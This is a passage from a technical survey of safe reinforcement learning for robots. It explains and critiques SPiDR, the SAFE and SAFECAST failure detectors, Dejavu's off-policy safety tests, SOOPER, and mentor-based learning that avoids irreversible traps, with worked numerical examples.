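*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) looks for danger while the policy is still training in simulation. The method counts harm separately from reward, as a cost, and limits the expected total. A policy can respect this limit in every simulator and still exceed it on the real robot, so the researchers derive an upper bound on the real cost:

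$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s,a)\right]$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the policy's average cost across the randomised simulators. $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real next states or, if outcomes are random, between their distributions. The constant $L$ is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. For example, if the discount is 0.99, $L$ is 2 per metre and the simulators are wrong by 1 cm on average, the second term is about 2. A policy with a simulated cost of 5 could then have a real cost of up to 7.

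Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore runs the same action from the same state in $n$ simulators and measures how much the results differ. For a single number, such as the robot's position, the disagreement is the variance

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - \bar{x}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction of simulator $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average prediction. If the state contains several numbers, SPiDR adds up their variances.

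Suppose three simulators predict that a push will move the robot 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 metres. The average is 0.11, and the disagreement is $(0.01^2 + 0 + 0.01^2)/3$, or about 0.00007. If they predict 0.05, 0.30 and 0.55 metres, the average is 0.30 and the disagreement is $(0.25^2 + 0 + 0.25^2)/3$, or about 0.042. The predictions are 25 times as far apart, and squaring makes the disagreement 625 times as large.

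During training, the method replaces the ordinary cost $c$ of each step with

$$\tilde{c} = c + \lambda v$$

and looks for the policy with the most reward whose total $\tilde{c}$ stays within the limit. The engineer picks a $\lambda$ that makes the penalty roughly as large as the ordinary cost. With $\lambda = 24$, the second push in the example would add 1.0 to the cost and the first only 0.0016.

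The bound multiplies the size of an error by how much an error can matter, much like the formula for danger. But $L$ is set by the worst place in the whole problem, and SPiDR absorbs it into the constant $\lambda$. If the simulators disagree equally about a foot's position on flat ground and on a ledge, the penalty is the same in both places. Falling off the ledge still counts against the policy as usual, but the policy may also avoid flat ground that is uncertain but harmless. A separate $L$ for each state would fix this, but the engineer would have to estimate it from the same simulators, which may be inaccurate.

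### Results in simulation and on two robots

The researchers first tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, including walking, steering around hazards and driving a race car. In the test versions, they changed settings that had stayed fixed during training, such as friction or the length of a robot's torso. SPiDR kept unsafe behaviour within the limit on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in one simulator exceeded it on all six. On the three tasks where they varied the number of simulators used to measure disagreement, eight or more were enough, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

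They then ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car's penalty counted leaving the arena and hitting obstacles, with harder impacts weighted more heavily. The Go1's penalty counted the time steps in which any joint came close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the penalty within the limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation went well over the limit on both, although they had met it in simulation.

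SPiDR completed every trial on the Go1. RAMU, another method for coping with uncertain dynamics, followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because RAMU had trained in one simulator without randomisation.

Setting a stricter cost limit in simulation is simpler, but it didn't work on the real car, even with the limit set to zero. This suggests that it matters where the policy is cautious, although the training method also had trouble finding any policy that met that limit.

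Caution did not reduce reward by much on these robots. The Go1 walked about as well with SPiDR as with ordinary randomisation. The race car earned more reward with SPiDR, because under the less cautious policy it drove too fast and overshot its target.

An outside test was less favourable to SPiDR. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings*, Han and Feng (2026) compared it with ordinary randomisation on two simulated tasks. One of these, a navigation task called PointGoal2, was also among the original six.

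| Task | Cost limit | Cost, ordinary randomisation | Cost, SPiDR | Reward, ordinary randomisation | Reward, SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 10 | 35.9 | 11.2 | 83.2 | 43.4 |
| Driving in traffic | 20 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 405 | 280 |

On PointGoal2, SPiDR lost almost half of the reward and still slightly exceeded the cost limit. In the driving task, it lost 31% of the reward and reduced the cost by 14%, which was enough to meet the limit. The driving rewards varied greatly, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Han and Feng developed a competing method that had lower costs and higher rewards than SPiDR on both tasks. They warn that a penalty like SPiDR's can make the agent too cautious when the simulators vary widely, and that the agent may even stop moving.

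The penalty weight also affects how much caution reduces performance. For the real robots, the SPiDR researchers recommend starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run can then be safe without any real data, but finding the best balance takes repeated runs on the robot. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) found that SPiDR stayed safe on three simulated benchmarks only when the penalty was tuned for each one.

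### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

Disagreement shows that some of the simulators must be wrong, but it doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the three simulators that predicted 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 metres all leave out a patch of ice, and the real robot slides 0.40 metres. The average prediction is wrong by 0.29 metres, but the disagreement is still 0.00007, so the penalty is almost zero. Adding more simulators that leave out the ice wouldn't fix this.

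The proof excludes such cases by assumption. Let $p_\mu$ be the average of the simulators' predicted distributions and $p^*$ the real one. As and colleagues assume that, for every state and action,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_\mu) \le \varepsilon$$

The KL divergence on the left measures how badly $p_\mu$ predicts real outcomes. It is infinite if something happens in reality that has zero probability in every simulator. On the ice, no finite $\varepsilon$ would satisfy the assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply. When the assumption does hold, the proof gives, with high probability,

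$$D \le C_1 v + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n}$$

More simulators shrink the last two terms but not the one with $\varepsilon$, which stands for errors that the simulators share.

A second assumption is that the predictions differ by some minimum amount in every state. Without it, $v$ could be too small to cover a modest error. The constant $C_1$ is 2 divided by the smallest average distance between the predictions and their mean. In the first push, this distance is about 0.0067 metres, so $C_1$ must be at least about 300. In the second push, the first term of the bound would then be 12.5 metres, although the predictions are at most half a metre apart. A penalty large enough for the proof could make the learner far too cautious, which helps to explain why engineers tune $\lambda$ by experiment.

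The paper also describes a choice between two actions in which all the simulators share an error. They might give the first action a 55% chance of leading to a costly state and the second 50%, while the real chances are 60% and 55%. The limit allows 55%, so only the second action is safe. Ordinary randomisation picks the first, which earns more. SPiDR's measure is almost the same for both actions, at 0.2475 for the dangerous one and 0.25 for the safe one, because it also counts the ordinary randomness of each outcome. A penalty of the right size could still lead to the safe choice by using up part of the cost limit, but it wouldn't identify the dangerous action.

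The simulated race car experiment was a practical test of a shared error, because every training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground that the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. Ordinary randomisation failed even when the researchers widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

SPiDR probably succeeded here because high speed caused both problems. It turns small differences between the training simulators into large differences in where the car ends up, and it makes tyre forces matter more. The penalty slowed the car down, which reduced both effects. A patch of ice missing from the simulators might not be linked in this way to differences between their predictions.

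### Alarms while the robot acts

If training misses a danger, a detector may still pick up signs of failure while the robot is working. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents one for general-purpose robot models such as OpenVLA and π0, a predecessor of π0.7. Such models succeed on 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones.

The detector uses the model's internal activity, the numbers in its last layer before it produces a command. The researchers found that these numbers looked similar when the robot was failing at different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the numbers into a failure score at each moment. They had to label only whether each run had succeeded, not when things went wrong. Calculating the score took less than a millisecond.

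They tested the detector with three robot models in simulation and one on a real arm. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would get 50% and a perfect detector would get 100%. Across the simulated tests, the two versions of the detector averaged 81% and 82% on familiar tasks and 77% and 78% on new ones.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier detectors, and the two best ones look for unfamiliar activity. Gu and colleagues adapted both to use failed runs as well, but the adapted detectors averaged only 66% and 71% on new tasks. This makes sense, because a robot can succeed at an unfamiliar task.

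A detector with an AUC of 78% may miss many failures in practice. If the scores of failed and successful runs both followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 42% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%.

The alarms often came early in a run, sometimes before a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help. In two examples from the real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm at that point may save time on a failed task, but it may come too late to keep a dropped glass from breaking.

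Early alarms can also be misleading. If an alarm sounds in the first second and the robot drops a cup in the twentieth for an unrelated reason, a score for the whole run counts this as a correct detection. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore also measures whether the detector is right at each moment.

### Choosing a threshold

To turn a failure score into an alarm, a detector needs a threshold. These detectors set it by *conformal calibration*, which uses successful runs that they didn't train on.

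Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. She notes the highest failure score in each run, orders the 19 scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 18th, say 0.62. The highest score from a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only in the last two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

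In practice the threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be alarming while it waits. The engineer can average the scores of successful runs at each moment, find each run's largest excess over that average, and apply the same procedure to those excesses. If the 18th largest excess is 0.25, the threshold is 0.35 when the average is 0.10 and 0.65 when it is 0.40.

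The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way, and it would give false alarms in 10% of successful runs and correct alarms in 10% of failed ones.

Even a useful detector can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 80% of failures with a false alarm rate of 10%. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Those 95 unnecessary stops are reasonable if a failure could injure someone, but not if it would only mean dropping a sponge.

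The detectors don't account for these stakes, because they learn only from whether the robot completed its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, warns that a policy on real hardware may place objects accurately while exceeding force limits. A detector trained on task success would treat such a run as normal. The review adds that interventions on a real robot may come too late even if the policy seems to work. For example, if a robot needs two seconds to stop, an alarm one second before a collision cannot prevent it.

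Engineers could set a lower threshold for knives than for sponges. But to use the formula for danger directly, they would need the probability of failure, which conformal calibration doesn't provide. For example, a score of 0.62 at the threshold doesn't mean a 62% chance of failure.

### Do the thresholds hold on a new task or body?

The false alarm guarantee holds only if new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. If a cluttered table raises every score by 0.3, many successful runs will set off the alarm. If a new task lowers every score, the robot may fail without a warning.

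In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the *SAFE* detector under such changes and built an improved version. To build it, they added distracting objects or reworded the instructions, ran the robot again, and used the new runs to train the detector and set its threshold. The tests on a real robot arm included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

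The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Each score is an average over nine threshold settings. The second column gives the scores for a detector that always predicts failure.

| Robot model and setting | Always predicts failure | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
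| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, both detectors scored lower than a detector that always predicts failure. That detector would be useless in practice because it would stop every run. It scores well because about 58% of the test runs failed, as its F1 implies. At that failure rate, a detector with an F1 of 0.41 at a single threshold would catch between 26% and 44% of the failures, depending on the number of false alarms. The improved detector would catch between 37% and 64%.

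Small numbers of runs add to the problem. For π0 on the real arm, the researchers had only 14 successful calibration runs from the original conditions. If an engineer set a threshold at the highest of 14 scores, there would be a 23% chance that more than 10% of successful runs would trigger false alarms in the long run, even if conditions did not change.

Part of the detector can transfer from simulation. When Rajaprakash and colleagues trained the detector on simulated runs and set its threshold on real ones, it did better than one trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. They note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes not represented in the extra runs.

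A new body is a harder test for a detector. Gu and colleagues trained separate detectors for two simulated robots, and say it isn't clear how well a detector would transfer between bodies or from simulation to reality. *SAFECAST* changed the scenes, instructions and tasks, but its tests on real robots all used the same type of arm.

The threshold may work poorly on a new body because the body may change the model's internal activity even when nothing is wrong. The threshold also depends on the time since the start of the run, so a slower arm might still be reaching for a cup when the threshold is set for an arm that has already lifted it.

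The safest course is to set the threshold again with successful runs on the new body. An engineer needs at least 19 successful runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and the robot has to make them before it has a reliable alarm. If it succeeds 30% to 60% of the time, as these models do on new tasks, it will fail about 13 to 44 times before it reaches 19 successes.

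## Can a borrowed policy be shown to be safe before it is used?

An alarm can stop a robot only after the borrowed policy has begun to act. Engineers can get evidence about the policy's safety earlier if the robot already works safely under another policy, such as a slow controller written by hand. The existing policy is the *baseline*, and the borrowed policy that might replace it is the *candidate*. In most of what follows, as with SPiDR, a policy is safe if its expected cost stays within a limit.

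### Testing a policy on another policy's records

Suppose the walker with a 3% chance of slipping has a baseline that takes the ledge on 10% of trips and the detour on the rest. The candidate would take the ledge on 30%. Among 1,000 recorded trips, about 100 cross the ledge, and about 14 of those end in a fall. The candidate would choose the ledge three times as often, so the engineer gives each ledge trip a weight of 3 and each detour trip a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The weighted records contain 42 falls, which is about what the candidate would cause in 1,000 trips. The engineer gets this estimate without running the candidate or modeling the ledge.

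The baseline policy has to take the candidate's actions occasionally, because reweighting the records can't make up for actions that were never recorded. Taking those actions carries some of the risk of using the candidate itself.

Most tasks involve many choices, and each needs its own ratio. For a baseline $\pi$ and a candidate $\tilde\pi$, the weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

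These products quickly become extreme. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 50 recorded actions, the weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Suppose each step offers two actions. The baseline picks them equally often, and the candidate picks them 60% and 40% of the time. A typical 50-step record contains each action 25 times and has a weight of only 0.36. The weights still average 1 in the long run, but about a tenth of the records supply more than half of the total. With 1,000 steps, more than half of the total comes from records that the baseline would produce less than once in a billion episodes. An engineer will almost never see one, so the estimated cost will usually be far too low.

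### Capping the weights

Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, trains each candidate in a simulator and penalises it for departing from the baseline, which keeps most ratios close to 1. It also caps the weights. For a recorded episode of $H$ steps with discount $\gamma$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$, the cost estimate is

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\, c_t$$

Each cost is weighted only by the choices up to that step, because later choices can't affect it. In the experiments, the cap $\rho_{\max}$ was about 2.7.

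The cap limits how quickly behaviour can change. If the baseline takes the ledge on 2% of trips, its records are a poor test of a candidate that always takes it, because the weight would be 50. The same records can test a candidate that takes the ledge on 5.4% of trips. If that candidate passes and becomes the new baseline, its records can test a further increase. Four promotions are enough to get from 2% to 100%, provided every candidate is safe enough to pass.

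### A bound that allows repeated checks

An engineer would like to check the evidence after every batch of records and stop as soon as it is good enough, but ordinary confidence bounds aren't reliable when the evidence is checked repeatedly. Each check adds another chance of a false result, so a standard test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each of ten equal batches, gives a false result nearly 20% of the time.

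Dejavu uses a bound based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let $Y$ be a record's cost estimate, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the limit on the same scale. Each record multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y)$$

where the gambler chooses the size of the bet, $\lambda$, before seeing the record. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the gambler can't expect to gain. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If a candidate passes only when the gambler has 40 units, an unsafe candidate has at most a 2.5% chance of ever passing, however often the engineer looks.

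The same calculation gives an upper bound $U_n$ on the candidate's estimated cost after $n$ records. The candidate passes when

$$U_n + \frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \le \ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost limit and $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step. The second term allows for costs after the recording ends. A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the robot starts a fresh set of records. If a candidate doesn't pass within a fixed amount of data, the old baseline stays and the next candidate can use the same records.

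The bound needs a lot of data. With the published settings for one experiment, even a candidate with no recorded cost would need about 430 episodes to pass its first test. Doubling the cap would roughly double that number, because the bound has to allow for larger costs in records the engineer hasn't seen.

### An error budget for endless tests

If every test had the same chance of error, a robot that kept testing new candidates could eventually promote an unsafe one. Dejavu therefore divides a total error probability $\alpha$ into the shares

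$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. From a total of 5%, the first three basic shares are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%.

Later shares of the permitted error would soon be too small for a test to finish in a reasonable time, so Dejavu also reallocates them. Each baseline gets one basic share, split between its first candidate and a reserve for later ones. When a candidate passes, its allowance goes to the first candidate tested against the next baseline, because a safe promotion uses none of the permitted error.

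If the total allowed risk is 5%, the first candidate gets 1.25%. The second gets 1.81% if the first passes and 0.63% if it fails. As long as every candidate passes, the amount rises towards 3.2%. The probability that the robot ever runs an unsafe policy is then at most 5%, plus the chance that the original baseline was unsafe.

### Assumptions that can fail unnoticed

The proof assumes that costs have a known maximum, that the original baseline is safe, and that the weights never exceed the cap. When a weight exceeds the cap, the cap lowers the candidate's estimated cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is.

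Engineers can check for this, because uncapped weights average 1. Tangri and Calliess report that the capped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in their three experiments, so the assumption failed in all of them. If the loss were equal at every step, then under their formula the estimate could be too low by up to 20, 8 and 1.3, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The true errors may have been much smaller, but the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover these runs. The evidence that the policies were safe comes from separate test episodes.

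A failure of independence is harder to notice because nothing in the test would reveal it. The engineer must not use the current baseline's records, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose a candidate. Correcting the simulator with those records and then training a better candidate in it breaks this rule. Using separate records for the correction avoids the problem.

The test also assumes that episodes are independent and that the target's dynamics don't change. If the walker records its trips in summer and the ledge then ices over, the records only cover a dry ledge, and a dangerous candidate may pass. A heavier load or a worn joint can have the same effect. The limit also applies to the average, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster.

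### Why a bad simulator wastes data

Dejavu's test uses records only from the target, so the simulator's errors can't raise the chance of a false pass above the permitted level. They can only make the candidate policies worse. If the simulator underestimates costs, the candidates' true costs will be close to the limit or above it.

When costs vary a lot between episodes, the number of records needed to show that a candidate is safe grows roughly in proportion to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the gap between the limit and the candidate's average estimated cost. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data needed. In the experiment with a limit of 5, a first candidate with an average estimate of 3 would need more than 1,000 episodes on average. If every candidate is unsafe, the robot will probably keep using its old baseline, which is safe but doesn't improve.

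Tangri and Calliess tested this with simulators they had deliberately made too optimistic. The "real" target was also a simulation in all three tasks.

| Task | What has a cost | How the target differed from the simulator | Average steps used in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Each step above 3.21 metres per second | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, less damping | 9.57 million |
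| PointGoal | Each step in a hazard region | Similar changes, plus a delay of one step | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Each visit to an icy tile | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

The experiments allowed a 10% chance that a run would ever use an unsafe policy, including 2.5% for the original baseline. Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within this allowance and earned more reward than the other safe methods, SPiDR and high-confidence policy improvement. The latter, a test from 2015, also reweights old records but hardly improved on the baseline. A method that trained directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

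The large number of steps is the main practical obstacle. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 133 hours to take 9.57 million steps. SPiDR used target data only to tune its penalty.

### Exploring with a policy to fall back on

A learner could gather evidence faster by trying new actions itself, if a safe policy could take over in time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develop this idea in a method called SOOPER. The safe policy, called the prior, can come from a simulator with the wrong dynamics or from old recordings. At each step, the learner may take its own action $a_t$ only if

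$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $d$ is the cost budget. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then letting the prior act for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and discounting is negligible. The learner may take the action if $Q$ is 5, but the prior acts instead if $Q$ is 7.

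SOOPER learns several models of the target's dynamics and raises the estimated cost wherever they disagree. As the models improve, the prior takes over less often. The learner also trains inside these models, where an episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the learner gets a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. This encourages it to find behaviour that earns more reward than the prior without triggering a takeover.

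The prior must meet the cost limit under everything in the learner's initial set of possible dynamics, and that set must include the real dynamics. The second condition fails if every simulator leaves out the ice. The first must hold in all states, including ones the prior would never reach by itself. A policy that always takes the detour may be safe on its own route but exceed the limit if it has to take over in the middle of a ledge.

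Under these and some technical assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and that its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. They also tested it in simulation on five tasks, using priors trained with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five and performed at least about as well as any other method that did.

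The next experiment used a remote-controlled toy race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, and the learner continued training on the real car. Over five runs, the learner ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and met the cost constraint throughout. This is direct evidence that a learner can safely improve on an advisor from a simulator, although mistakes here were easy to reverse because the car could be put back after touching a tyre.

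SOOPER's rule counts costs that have already occurred, but not risks that the learner has taken and survived. Suppose that a fall from the ledge costs 100, the budget is 10 and the prior always turns back. For the walker that slips on 3% of its steps, the rule permits a first step out, because that step and the step back have an expected cost of 5.9. It also permits a second, because the three steps then remaining have an expected cost of 8.7. It forbids a third, so the walker turns back. The full four-step trip has an expected cost of 11.5, which exceeds the budget. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because sudden falls don't fit the paper's assumption of smooth dynamics with bell-shaped noise. But it is a reason for caution in tasks where a single step can be fatal.

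### Learning from a mentor without irreversible mistakes

Some mistakes put the learner in a state it can never recover from, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a trap. If one of two identical doors leads to a trap, the learner can't work out which one to open, however clever it is. A mentor who knows can tell it, but a learner that always asks never becomes independent.

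Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that on some problems, any learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof uses a problem whose situations fall into many small groups, where the learner can't infer the right action in one group from the right action in another. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the learner guesses so often that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

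The result is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the learner asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also asks an occasional extra question to improve its predictions.

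Their main theorem compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor's policy would earn from the same start. Over $T$ steps, both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of values that describe a situation. Both therefore shrink towards zero per step, even in a world with traps and infinitely many states. But the improvement can be very slow. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if one number described the situation, and about 534,000 if ten did. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity between situations, which no current detector of unfamiliar inputs provides.

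Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor's behaviour, one of which must be true. At each step, it either acts or lets the advisor act. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

Kosoy's main theorem implies that the learner's average loss, compared with the best possible policy, then tends to zero as the learner plans further ahead. The bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of requests for help grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, 16 times as long therefore halves the bound on the loss and doubles the number of requests. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states, and its bounds grow quickly with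 the number of hypotheses.

### If the mentor is safe only in its own body

Suppose the mentor slips on 0.1% of ledge steps and recommends the ledge to the walker, which slips on 3%. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with the mentor's policy carried out in the learner's own world, where it makes the walker fall on 14% of crossings. A learner that copies this policy perfectly has no shortfall, yet it is almost certain to fall within 100 crossings. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor's policy does in the learner's body.

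Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor's policy will eventually cause a catastrophe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

The consequences are worse for Kosoy's learner, because the theorem's main assumption is false if the advisor's route leads the learner into a trap. The algorithm treats an action as safe once the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The learner can therefore cross the ledge without asking because the advisor is willing to cross it.

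Both guarantees become useful again if the mentor chooses actions for the learner's body. A driver needs experience with the loaded lorry, not just small cars, to say when it should brake. Letting the mentor operate the learner's body remotely may also help, since the mentor then sees how that body responds. But the mentor's first attempts are as risky as anyone else's.

### What each method takes as already safe

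Some methods need neither a mentor nor a fallback policy. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that can either follow a given policy or do nothing. The learner avoids learning from situations so unfamiliar that an error might be catastrophic. If every situation is that unfamiliar, it cannot safely find out where the policy works. Doing nothing must also be safe, which is true for a robot standing on flat ground but not for one in mid-stride.

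Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, start from a low-level controller. Their policy trains on a simplified drone that can take any commanded tilt instantly. On the full model of the drone, a separate controller has to produce the tilt, with some error. They prove that the drone stays in its safe region for the whole flight with probability at least

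$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-a}\,(e_0 + bD)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted risk in the simplified model, and $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's motion. $e_0$ is the starting error, $a$ is the fraction of error left after each step, $D$ is the limit on the total change in the commands, and $b$ is the error that each unit of that change adds.

Suppose $\delta$ is 1%, $L$ is 0.1, $e_0$ is 0.05, $b$ is 0.2 and $D$ is 1. The bound is 94% if the controller removes half of its error at each step, but falls to 74% if it removes only a tenth. The guarantee requires no trial flights with the new policy, but it does require reliable figures for the controller and a simplified model that predicts the drone's movement correctly whenever the tilt is right.

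The table compares what these methods and SPiDR need, and what happens if the borrowed behaviour suits only another body.

| Method | What must already be safe or known | If the borrowed behaviour suits only another body |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | A baseline that works safely on the learner's own body | An unsafe candidate will probably fail the test |
| SOOPER | A prior that can take over safely in any state | No guarantee if the prior is itself unsafe for the learner |
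| SPiDR | Simulators whose combined predictions are close to reality | No guarantee if all the simulators share the error |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor whose actions are safe for the learner | The learner repeats the mentor's mistakes |
| Kosoy | An advisor that never leads the learner into a trap | The learner may enter a trap without asking |
| Plaut | The option of doing nothing | The learner does nothing where an error might be catastrophic |
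| Rabiei and colleagues | A controller with known accuracy and a correct simplified model | No guarantee if the model's movements are wrong for the learner |

Dejavu gives the most direct check on a borrowed policy, because it uses records of what happened to the learner's own body. A newly built robot has no such records, so some policy has to act before anyone has certified it, unless the robot's engineers can design a baseline that is safe by construction. In two of their three tasks, Tangri and Calliess ran the original baseline for 256 episodes to check that it was safe.
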